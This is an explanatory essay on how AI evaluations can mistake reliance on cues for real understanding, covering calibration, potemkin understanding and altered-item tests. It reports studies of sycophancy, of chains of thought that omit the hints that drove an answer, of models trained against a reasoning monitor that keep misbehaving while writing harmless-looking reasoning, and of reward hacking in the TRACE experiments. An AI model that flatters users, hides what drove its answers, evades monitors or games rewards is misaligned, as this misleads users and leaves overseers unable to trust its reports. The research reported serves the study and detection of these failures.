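Pfungst's questioners gave Hans the answer without meaning to. People can do the same with a language model by putting their opinion into the question. Someone who asks "This is a memory problem, isn't it?" instead of "What is causing this error?" has already suggested an answer. A model that tends to agree with users will then repeat their opinion, usually with reasons and in the same confident tone as any other answer. Researchers call this tendency *sycophancy*.

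Training could produce this tendency to agree with users. Developers train models to be friendly and encouraging, as The Yale Review notes, using people's preferences between answers. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, agreement earns a higher reward. It would do so even if raters cared only about accuracy, as long as users were usually right, because the right answer would then match the user's opinion in most training cases. The user's opinion would work like the cue in the two-signal example, and would fail when the user is mistaken and most needs correction.

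In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. We can't infer from this how strong the tendency is in later models.

When a model tends to agree with its users, its agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose a user is 70 per cent sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question, and a model that judges such questions independently is right 85 per cent of the time. If that model agrees, the user can be 93 per cent sure. If the model would have agreed in any case, the user should still be only 70 per cent sure. If it simply agrees half the time and judges independently the other half, its agreement should raise the user's confidence to only 79 per cent. The user can't tell from the reply which kind of model produced it.

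In this example, the model automatically agrees half the time and contradicts the user only when it has judged independently. Its disagreement should lower the user's confidence from 70 to 29 per cent, as much as disagreement from a fully independent model would, so a reply that contradicts the view in a question deserves more attention than one that confirms it.

Users add relevant facts to their questions as well as cues. If a patient mentions that a rash appeared two days after they started a new drug, a doctor or a model should take that into account. If the patient adds that it is surely an allergy, that is an opinion about the answer. A user can usually leave out the opinion and keep the facts. A user can also ask the question in two separate conversations and suggest a different answer in each. If the model agrees both times, its agreement doesn't support either answer.

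### When confidence is informative

A model's stated confidence is useful when someone has checked it against the model's accuracy on similar questions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) made this comparison for models working on logical proofs and found none of them well calibrated overall. The three best, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had average errors of 0.12 to 0.13. But at the highest level of confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy was only 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5. When GPT-5.2 reported maximum confidence on these tasks, it was very likely right. Gemini 3.1 had a gap of 0.12 at the same level, so its maximum confidence was a less reliable sign of a correct answer.

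Badly calibrated confidence scores can still be useful if they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A team that has found its model to be right 83 per cent of the time when its stated confidence is 98 per cent can treat 98 as 83. It can also have people check the least confident answers first. This correction holds only for the kind of question the team tested. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* cites evidence that models' self-assessment gets worse on unfamiliar data, even where it was informative before, as happened to the two-signal learner when its cue became random.

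Where no such measurements exist, a user can ask the same question several times in fresh conversations. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays that each sounded definite, and the disagreement showed that it had no reliable answer. Consistent answers are weaker evidence that a model is right, because a model that relies on a cue may give the same wrong answer whenever the cue is present.

Good calibration also doesn't show that a system grasps its task. A network that relied on differences between hospitals to predict pneumonia could have been perfectly calibrated at the hospitals where it was trained. Of the patients it gave a 30 per cent chance of pneumonia, 30 per cent would have had it. A doctor there would have had good reason to trust the figure, but would not have known whether it was based on the patient's lungs or on which hospital took the X-ray.

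## Why the system's own explanation does not settle the question

Hans could not explain why he had stopped at the seventh tap, but a language model can write an explanation of how it reached its answer. Asking for one is an obvious way to find out whether the model relied on a cue. With a reasoning model, asking may be unnecessary because people can already read its chain of thought.

A system's explanation of its answer, like a statement of confidence, is more output that someone has to check. Training mostly rewards text that resembles good explanations or that raters like, and it rarely compares an explanation with what happened inside the model. An explanation can therefore be *plausible* (convincing to a reader) without being *faithful* (accurate about what produced the answer).

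An explanation that a model writes after its answer cannot have helped produce that answer. A chain of thought written before the answer can, because the model computes each new token from the text so far. But that text also includes the question, so a cue in the question can affect the answer directly or change which answer the reasoning supports.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out what a faithful chain of thought requires. The written steps must affect the answer, the answer must come from those steps alone, and the text must disclose every critical factor. They also want the reasoning to be sound, but accept that a model may really have reasoned badly. In one of their examples, a question asks for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres. The correct answer is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. If the prompt contains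 the false hint that the sum is 32, a model might work out the third side correctly and then copy 32 without mentioning the hint, which a reader would mistake for an addition error.

Many researchers rely on a model's chain of thought as an account of how it works. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers that used chains of thought, and 21.7 per cent based a method or safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects the model's actual computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did so.

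### The hint experiment

Researchers test whether a model's explanations are faithful by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a different option from the one it chose, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably made the difference. The researchers keep only these cases and count how often the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

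In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts in which the right answer was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often picked that position on the next question too, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. When such cues pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks, and the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

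In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two reasoning models six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. When reinforcement learning led models to use hints more often, they mentioned using them in less than 2 per cent of cases.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports these results and extends the experiment to 12 reasoning models with publicly available parameters, some released in early 2026. Young used 498 questions from MMLU and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and every hint pointed to a wrong option. Given one of the five kinds of written hint, the models switched to that option in 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs. The table shows the percentage of the time that the reasoning acknowledged the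 hint, as judged by two methods.

| Hint | Switches | Stricter judge | Looser method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| A tag in the prompt lists it as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

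By the stricter judge, the overall rate was 69.7 per cent, and the rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The number of parameters a model uses per token hardly predicted its rate.

The two methods disagree most about the professor hint. The looser one counts any reasoning that contains certain phrases, such as "the professor believes", as acknowledging the hint, and sends only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. In the stricter one, Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Suppose a model writes that a professor favours C, then gives a chemical argument for C as if it had worked the answer out independently. The looser method counts this as an acknowledgement and the stricter one doesn't. The stricter method seems better for this purpose, because the model had chosen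 a different answer before it saw the hint.

The choice of judge also affects comparisons between models. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), ranks Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 models by the looser method and seventh by the stricter one. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Anthropic's study and 74.8 per cent in Young's, and Barez and colleagues cite a third study that found 59 per cent. Young attributes the higher figure partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A single rate for a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the hints were worded and what rule was used to judge the text.

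Some of the switches may also have nothing to do with the hint. Young asked each question without a hint only once, and a model that is unsure may change its answer anyway. The sixth kind of hint, which contained no text and only moved the target option to first place, gives a rough idea of how often this happens. It produced 186 switches. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row of the table were accidental, there was no hint effect for the reasoning to mention in those cases, and the stricter rate for the rest would be about 50 per cent instead of 35.5. The same correction would change the last two rows much less.

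People who see only the final answer learn less. Young used a cruder keyword search and found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told the models to select one answer, so they replied briefly and left out how they chose it. Either way, a user who cannot see the chain of thought should not expect the reply to mention the hint.

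### What a missing mention means

When a model's reasoning leaves out a hint from the prompt, the omission is better evidence that the hint had no effect if the model usually mentions hints that affect it. Suppose there is a one in three chance that a hint determined the answer, and the model never says it used a hint when it didn't. If it mentions influential hints 90 per cent of the time, reasoning that leaves the hint out lowers the chance to about 5 per cent. If it mentions them 25 per cent of the time, the chance only falls to about 27 per cent.

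Planted hints may also be unusually easy to mention, because they are sentences in the prompt and nearly all of those in Young's study point to a wrong answer. The cues that systems learn in training mostly point to right answers. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 worked on 445 logic puzzles and mentioned harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent. This result comes from only one model, but if the pattern is general, explanations would be least informative about the cues that normally lead to right answers. There is even less reason to expect a model to mention a habit such as associating "nobody" with contradictions, since nothing in the prompt describes it.

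Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that critics have concluded too much from these experiments. A short text can't list everything that influenced a large computation, so an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. They repeated the hint experiment on three small models and found no mention of the hint in at least 80 per cent of the cases where a model switched its answer. They then tested the same texts in other ways.

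Their most informative test separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after a certain question and a certain piece of reasoning. They then compare

direct effect = p(question with hint, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original question, reasoning written under the hint) − p(original question, original reasoning)

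For the indirect effect, the model is given the reasoning it wrote under the hint but not the hint itself. With the professor hint, that reasoning raised the probability of the hinted answer in all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though it didn't mention the professor. The reasoning therefore affected the answer and wasn't just added after the model had settled on one.

This is good evidence that reasoning text sometimes matters, but it doesn't show that the text gives the real reason. A model that has seen the hint might invent an argument for C, and that argument could then push the answer further towards C. To understand why the model favoured C, someone would still need to know about the professor.

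Zaman and Srivastava also generated many texts for each question. For one model, the chance that at least one text mentioned the professor reached about 90 per cent with 16 attempts. They take this to mean that the model usually omits the hint for lack of space. But if each text independently had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would also produce at least one mention about 90 per cent of the time, and a user normally reads only one text. For the other two small models, the figure stayed below 50 per cent, and more attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was in tags or visual marks.

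Their basic point still holds despite these objections. Failing to mention a hint does not prove that everything else in the explanation is false. Their figures for omission are uncertain, because the language model they used to detect mentions found only 31 per cent of the mentions that people had found. When they excluded every text that contained words from the hint, the results of their other tests still held.

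### When the answer depends on the text

Reasoning text is more informative when the model cannot solve the problem without it. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. It may produce 56 immediately after "7 × 8 =", but to multiply two six-digit numbers it usually needs to write down intermediate results and use them later. Those results are then part of the computation, much as they are for a person working on paper.

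One way to check whether a model's answer depended on its written reasoning is to alter the text. If someone changes an intermediate result and the final answer changes to match, the answer depended on that result. Barez and colleagues give the opposite example, in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144 and the model still answered 12. Sometimes the original text is enough. In another of their examples, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 and then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides. The correct length is 13, but it can't have come from the written calculation.

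These tests can mislead in both directions. A model may have used a step and still get the right answer without it, because it can reach that answer another way. Or its answer may change only because the edited text is unlike anything it would have written.

*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026), a paper on machine consciousness, reviews work by Sathyanarayanan and colleagues. They found that models' answers depended more on their reasoning text when problems needed more computation and when developers had trained the models for reasoning. Larger models without that training often answered without relying on the text.

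Training can also make the text less informative. Baker and colleagues, whose work both papers discuss, trained models with a reward that depended partly on whether a second model found signs of misbehaviour in their reasoning. With enough of this training, the models continued to misbehave but wrote reasoning that looked harmless, because the reward favoured it.

### People misreport their reasons too

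People also give wrong explanations of their own judgements. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a test in which shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the one furthest to the right. When asked why, they talked about quality and did not mention position. Turpin and colleagues found a closely similar result with the position of answer options.

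Šekrst describes a more extreme case than Pfungst's slowness to notice his own head jerks. In some patients with severe epilepsy, surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. If researchers show the word "walk" only to the right half, the patient may get up and walk. The left half, which controls speech, has not seen the word, but the patient still gives a fluent explanation for walking.

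An explanation that misdescribes how a system reached its answer doesn't show that the system fails to grasp its task. A person can add correctly and describe the method wrongly, and researchers have found a language model doing the same. Such errors in people don't make models' explanations more reliable, but they show that reporting one's reasons and having good ones are separate abilities.

### Correct definitions and wrong applications

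A model can also explain a rule correctly and then fail to apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It explained the scheme correctly, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the words did not rhyme. The researchers call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham Potemkin villages.

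The researchers argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Somebody who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, for example, will get both the definition and the poems wrong. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the usual misunderstandings, and the researchers call such a set a *keystone*. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, it may answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong.

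The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they asked it to classify examples, produce an example under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. In a separate test, they had models produce an example or a counterexample and later asked the same model which of the two it was. The table shows error rates in per cent. The last column shows how often a model disagreed with its own earlier output.

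| Model | Classifying | Producing | Editing | Disagreed with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 | 2 |

The paper prints the first and last columns at twice these values, so that 1 corresponds to guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this makes the results look worse. A reader could indeed take 0.55 to mean 55 per cent wrong, when the average error rate in classification was 27.5 per cent. But the post also halves the figures for producing and editing examples. According to the paper, classification is the only one of these three tasks with doubled figures, so the average error rate for the other two really was 40 per cent.

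The post's more serious objection is that the researchers did not test people. Students often memorise a definition without being able to apply it, so defining a concept well but applying it badly may not be as alien as the paper claims. Mancoridis and colleagues answer a similar worry with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but a measured error rate for people would be more convincing. The critic guesses that people would have an error rate below 20 to 30 per cent, but has no data either. Some answers are also disputable because the examples of psychological bias came from 40 Reddit posts labelled by hired experts.

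The paper shows that a correct definition from these models did not reliably mean correct use, although the models are all old now and later ones may do better. Because the paper has no human results, it cannot show that the models' misunderstandings are unlike ours.

The researchers also conclude that the models' concepts are incoherent. The last column supports this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but much less for DeepSeek-R1, which almost always agreed with itself and still made many mistakes. R1 may have had consistent misconceptions, or standards that differed from the graders'.

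### Right results with wrong physics

An agent that does research can test its explanation against its own data. *Position* (Eulig, 2026), an ICML 2026 workshop paper, examined how well agents do this. Each agent had a simulation of particles passing a light detector in ice, and had to find out whether photon arrival times could distinguish electrons from muons, their heavier relatives.

A muon travels in a straight line, and light from one short part of its track reaches the detector almost all at once. An electron sets off a shower of particles whose light arrives over about ten nanoseconds. The share of photons that arrive within about one nanosecond of the first is therefore higher for muons, and measuring it is a good way to tell the two apart.

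Eulig looked for runs in which the agent's result held up but its explanation contradicted its own data or claimed to hold more widely than the data supported. This happened in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two Gemini 2.5 models. (The abstract of *Position* on the ICML website gives 4 of 8. The full paper treats a fourth Gemini run separately, because its result turned out to be wrong as well.)

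Three of the four Claude cases came from the five runs in which the agent got no guidance about what to measure. Those agents measured the share of photons in roughly the first quarter of each event's own duration. At a distance of 10 metres, the share was 92 per cent for electrons and 69 per cent for muons, which separates them well. The agents explained that electrons concentrate more of their light at the start. But with a fixed window of one nanosecond, the same data gave the opposite order, with 17 per cent for electrons and 37 per cent for muons.

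The agents' measure mostly reflected the number of photons. At 10 metres a typical electron event had 114 and a typical muon event 14. The more photons there are, the more likely it is that one arrives very late. If the last photon arrives after 100 nanoseconds instead of 40, the first quarter of the event lasts 25 nanoseconds instead of 10 and includes much more of the light. At 25 metres both particles produced only about four photons per event, so the number of photons no longer distinguished them, and both scored 51 per cent.

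In the fourth case, Eulig had put a false claim about electrons into the instructions. The agent rejected the claim based on the evidence, as did the agents in the other four runs of this kind. The agent in the fourth case then chose a different measure, the overall spread of arrival times. It justified this choice by claiming that geometry spreads a muon's light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, but in its own table the spread was 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 metres.

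When Eulig gave agents the right measure and the reasons for it, all five Claude runs used it correctly and noted where it became unreliable. None of the five unguided agents found a measure that worked across all distances.

Eulig designed the study and labelled the runs alone, and the numbers are small, so the results show that this kind of error occurs but not how common it is. The study also doesn't test whether the explanations matched the agents' actual reasoning. The agents may have reported their reasoning accurately and been wrong about the physics. A user therefore has to check separately whether an explanation is correct about the subject and whether it describes how the system reached its answer.

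### An explanation as a hypothesis

Eulig's remedy is to test the explanation by using it to make a prediction. An evaluator uses the agent's account of why its measure works to predict which particle should score higher at a distance that the agent did not use to support the claim. The evaluator then looks up that result or reruns the simulation. If the prediction fails, a person reviews the claim before anyone accepts it.

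This check exposed the error in four of the seven cases, and the contradicting numbers were already in the agents' output. The other three, which used the first-quarter measure, required a comparison with a measure already known to be good, which a researcher working on a new problem wouldn't have. Eulig devised both checks after labelling the runs, so their success on all seven cases doesn't show how many errors they would catch elsewhere. A wrong explanation can also pass if it happens to predict correctly at every distance tested.

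A model's explanation of its answer can also help an evaluator choose which detail to change first. If the model attributes its diagnosis to a rash that appeared after a new drug, the evaluator can change the timing of the rash and see whether the diagnosis changes. In a case history of several hundred words, this saves a good deal of searching. The explanation may also reveal a cue that nobody had suspected, such as an answer key in a tag. But the evaluator should still vary the cues that the explanation leaves out, especially those that usually point to the right answer.

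## Tests that separate the cue from the task

An evaluator who suspects that a system relies on a cue can run an *altered-item test*, changing either the cue or the task-relevant feature while holding the other fixed. If the system is doing the task, its answer should change with the relevant feature and stay the same when only the cue changes. Pfungst ran such a test when he stayed bent forward after Hans had tapped the right number, and Hans kept tapping.

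Altered items are still fair questions, unlike the incomplete items in a withheld-input test, so a system that grasps the task should get them right.

### What a pass is worth

A test result can help decide between two explanations only if they predict different results. Suppose one system, a task-follower, answers from the features that matter, and another, a cue-follower, goes by the cue. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a test on the odds between them:

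odds after the test = odds before × (probability of the result for a task-follower) / (probability of the result for a cue-follower)

On ordinary items, the cue and the task lead to the same answer. If systems that follow the cue and systems that do the task both pass 95 per cent of these items, any result is equally probable for both kinds. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so even a perfect score doesn't change the odds that the system being tested does the task, whether the test has twenty such items or two thousand.

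On conflict items, the cue and the task call for different answers. Suppose a task-follower passes 90 per cent of these and a cue-follower 10 per cent. If the system passes eight out of ten, the fraction is

(0.9⁸ × 0.1²) / (0.1⁸ × 0.9²) = 9⁸ / 9² = 9⁶ = 531,441

Someone who had thought a cue-follower a thousand times more likely should now favour the task-follower by about 531 to 1.

That enormous number applies only to the comparison between these two systems. A task-follower is 4.4 times as likely to produce this result as a system that guesses between two answers, so ten items are too few to rule out guessing. The same pass rate over forty items would raise the figure to about 380. The calculation also treats the items as independent. Ten sentences built from one template may all pass or all fail together, and would then provide little more evidence than one sentence.

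A system might also rely on a second cue that points to the right answer on every conflict item. It would then pass as often as a task-follower, and the fraction would again be 1. The test therefore rules out only the cue that the evaluator varied. Evaluators can reduce this problem by breaking many possible cues at once. When Pfungst made sure nobody present knew the answer, he removed every signal a person could give, before he knew whether Hans was watching or listening for it.

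### Building the items

In natural language inference, for example, crowd workers left a cue by using words such as "no" and "not" mostly in false hypotheses. To test whether a model relies on this cue, an evaluator first lists the ways it could be getting its answers. It may compare the meanings of the two sentences, look for negative words, or go by how many words the sentences share. The evaluator then writes items on which these methods would give different answers. Here are four hypotheses for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field".

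| Hypothesis | Correct answer | Answer that the negative-word cue suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No dogs are running | False | False |
| There are dogs in a field | True | True |
| The dogs are standing still | False | True |
| The dogs are not standing still | True | False |

A model that relies only on the negative words gets the first two right and the last two wrong. The first two are still necessary, because a model that fails all four may be unable to handle sentences like these.

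The evaluator also needs controls, which are changes that should make no difference. Replacing the dogs with horses in both sentences leaves all four correct answers the same. If accuracy drops anyway, the model is sensitive to changes in general, and a drop on the conflict items is weaker evidence about negative words. In a multiple-choice test, the simplest control is to reorder the options. Ranaldi and Zanzotto found in *HANS, are you clever?* (2024) that this alone significantly lowered language models' scores on four benchmarks.

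Evaluators should write down what each explanation predicts before they run the test, because it is easy to find a cue that fits the failures afterwards. Suppose a system fails five items, and an evaluator then checks 200 unrelated features, each present in half of all items. By chance alone, about six of them will be present in all five failures.

Finally, the person questioning a chatbot should not know the answers. If the questioner asks "Are you sure?" only after a wrong answer, a system that guesses between two options and switches whenever it is challenged will always end up right. Having a program ask every question in fixed words avoids this. If people mark the answers, they should not know which system wrote them, because they may read a vague answer more generously when it comes from the system they favour.

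### Two tests from 2019

Two studies of early language models show how much such a test can change the interpretation of a good score. The first, *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019), examined a benchmark of short arguments. Each item has a claim, a reason, and two statements, and the system must choose the statement that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right choice is "Other search engines do not redirect to Google", and the wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google".

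BERT, a leading language model of the time, chose the right statement in 77 per cent of items in its best run, while untrained people averaged 80. The researchers doubted that BERT had the necessary knowledge of the world, so they looked for cues. In 64 per cent of items, the word "not" was in only one of the two statements, and that statement was the right one in 61 per cent of those items. When they trained and tested BERT on the statements alone, without the claim or the reason, its best run still scored 71 per cent.

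They then made a second copy of each item with the claim reversed. When the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right choice becomes the statement that all other search engines redirect to Google. A system that uses only the two statements makes the same choice both times, so it gets exactly one item in each pair right. This holds for any cue in the statements, including cues nobody has noticed. On the paired items, BERT's best run scored 53 per cent and its average was 50.

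Cues probably explain most of BERT's success, since it could score 71 per cent without seeing any argument. But Niven and Kao went slightly too far in concluding that it had learnt nothing about argument comprehension. A model that followed the original arguments but overlooked the reversal of the claim would also make the same choice twice and score 50 per cent.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) began with three cues that they expected models to use in natural language inference. The broadest was word overlap, or assuming that a hypothesis is true if all its words appear in the premise. This correctly links the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" to the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but it also accepts that hypothesis when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". The other two cues were narrower versions of word overlap. A model might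 accept any unbroken string of words from the premise, such as "the actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced", or any complete clause, such as "the artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" gives good reason to expect that models trained on MultiNLI would learn the word-overlap rule. In that dataset, 2,158 examples supported the rule and 261 contradicted it. About half of those 261 had a negative word only in the premise, so a model could learn that as a second cue and still follow the overlap rule elsewhere.

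Their test, called HANS after the horse, has 30,000 items built from 30 sentence templates. Half the templates support the cues and half contradict them. The researchers chose nouns that could plausibly take either role in the sentence, so that a model could not just pick the more likely event. They also used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each construction the test required, so that unfamiliar grammar would not explain a failure.

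All four models tested were nearly always right when the cue pointed to the right answer, but mostly scored below 10 per cent when it pointed to the wrong one. They included BERT, which had scored 84 per cent on MultiNLI's own test set. The low scores are more informative than scores at chance would have been, because a model that merely found the sentences confusing would score about 50 per cent, and one that is wrong nearly every time must be following some consistent pattern.

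McCoy and colleagues also checked whether the items were too hard. Three linguists got 97 per cent right, and 95 crowd workers averaged 76 per cent. The crowd workers found these items harder than ordinary ones, but they scored about the same whether the cue was helpful (75 per cent) or misleading (77 per cent). The difficulty people had therefore does not explain the models' lopsided errors.

Both studies tested small models trained specifically for the benchmark used. They provide evidence about a testing method, but little evidence about how a language model from 2026 would do on the same items.

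### Counting the ears on a rabbit

A more recent test uses pictures. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, generated realistic images of familiar things, then edited each image to change the number of some part, for instance giving a rabbit four ears or a car six wheels. The model has to choose how many ears the rabbit has from four options. It can get the original image right either by counting the ears or by relying on the fact that rabbits normally have two, but it can only get the edited image right by counting.

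| | Ordinary images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary images, but two smaller, openly available models did much better on the edited ones, with 64.6 and 62.1 per cent. Across all the models, 77 per cent of the wrong answers on edited images were the usual number.

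The human figures are majority votes by 25 people per image, each of whom saw it for a few seconds. A majority vote filters out individual mistakes. If each person were independently right 70 per cent of the time, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. One person working alone might therefore score below 97.5 per cent, and the real gap between a person and a model is probably somewhat smaller than it appears in the table. The votes still show that the edited images are readable, which the test requires.

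Alzahrani and colleagues argue that if the models were just bad at counting, their errors would be spread over many different numbers, and that the concentration on the usual number means they favour prior knowledge over what the image shows. But poor eyesight could also produce this pattern, since someone who could not quite make out a rabbit's ears would sensibly answer "two". The models also did much worse on edited images with more parts to count, with accuracy of 69 per cent when the right answer was two and 20 per cent when it was seven or more. Their answers depended heavily on the usual number, but this could be partly because they found the parts hard to see.

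Further tests narrow down the source of the cue. Calling a parrot "the animal" made almost no difference, so the models were not just responding to the name in the question. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised average accuracy by 4.3 points, which suggests that recognising the animal was part of the problem. Telling the models that some images had unrealistic counts, and to count only what they saw, also added 4.3 points. Accuracy was still only 53.8 per cent, so most of the errors did not come from misunderstanding the question.

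The researchers switched off the models' reasoning for the main results. When they turned it on for four of the open models, accuracy on the edited images rose by an average of 3.8 points. They did not try this with Sonnet 5 or the other commercial model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the figures for those two may understate their accuracy with reasoning on.

### Grading the rule as well as the answer

In all these tests, evaluators infer what a system relies on from its right and wrong answers. For some tasks, they can also ask the system to state the rule it used and grade that separately. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) did this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the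 solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Language models once did much worse than people on these puzzles. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports scores of 91 per cent for people and 25 per cent for GPT-4. Beger and colleagues counted only first attempts and found that people scored 73 per cent and OpenAI's o3 up to 77.

The models usually receive each grid as a table of numbers, with an arbitrary number for each colour, so they can find shortcuts in the numbers. In one puzzle, the answer is the middle colour in a row. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often and return the second smallest. This rule fits all the examples and gave the right answer for the new grid, but renumbering the colours could change its answer for the same picture.

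The researchers sorted the stated rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that did not fit the examples. The table gives percentages for models that could also run code. The third column is the share of right answers that came with an unintended or incorrect rule.

| Model | Right, grids as numbers | Of these, other than the intended rule | Right, grids as images | Intended rule stated, grids as images |
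|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 27 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 27 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 19 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

The share of right answers overstated how often the models found the intended rule when the puzzles were shown as numbers, but understated it when they were shown as images. Gemini stated the intended rule for nearly a quarter of the image puzzles but produced the right grid for only about one in seventeen. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so a model might find the right rule and still be unable to apply it.

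About 7 per cent of people's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, against 27 per cent of o3's, but this comparison is less reliable because another 19 per cent of people's right answers came with a rule that was unclear or with none at all. If all of those concealed unintended rules, the figure for people would be 26 per cent, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could well be smaller than the measured one. People also saw the puzzles as pictures, so the numbers could not have misled them.

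Some unintended rules may be reasonable readings of the examples that the puzzle's author did not think of. A few examples always fit more than one rule, and the author has no special authority over which one is correct. But the rules that depend on the numbers assigned to colours are shortcuts, because those numbers are arbitrary.

A model's stated rule, like any explanation it gives, may also differ from whatever produced its answer. The rule and the grid agreed in over 90 per cent of the cases the researchers checked. This makes the rules worth grading, but a model could have produced the grid another way and then described a rule that fits it. When the team ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, only about 55 per cent of the rules fell into the same category every time, so one stated rule is weak evidence of how a model generally approaches that puzzle. Renumbering the colours would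 be a more direct test. Beger and colleagues report that preliminary experiments on the original, harder ARC puzzles suggest models do depend too much on the standard numbers.

### How early the answer is available

Altered items work best when the evaluator already suspects a particular cue. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, a test that doesn't require such a suspicion. It relies on shortcuts usually taking less work than the task. If a model writes two pages of reasoning but could have given its answer after two lines, it may have used a shortcut.

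TRACE cuts off a model's reasoning at various points and makes it answer at once. At each point, the evaluator generates several answers and records their average reward. The TRACE score is the area under a graph of that reward against the share of the reasoning the model had available. If the average reward is 0.8 with none of the reasoning and 1 with a quarter of it or more, the area is about 0.98. If the reward is 0 up to a quarter, 0.2 at halfway, 0.4 at three quarters and 1 at the end, the area is about 0.28. The first pattern suggests a shortcut, while the second suggests that the model needed most of its reasoning.

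To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained small Qwen models in settings with a known shortcut. In one, the prompt for each mathematics problem included the right answer, disguised as an identification number. In another, the reward program accepted any negative number. Models learnt to exploit both while writing reasoning that looked normal. In the second, some solved the problem as usual and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reasoning* (2026), from MCML, a research centre to which two of the team belong, compares such a model to a student who knows the answer beforehand and works backwards to justify it.

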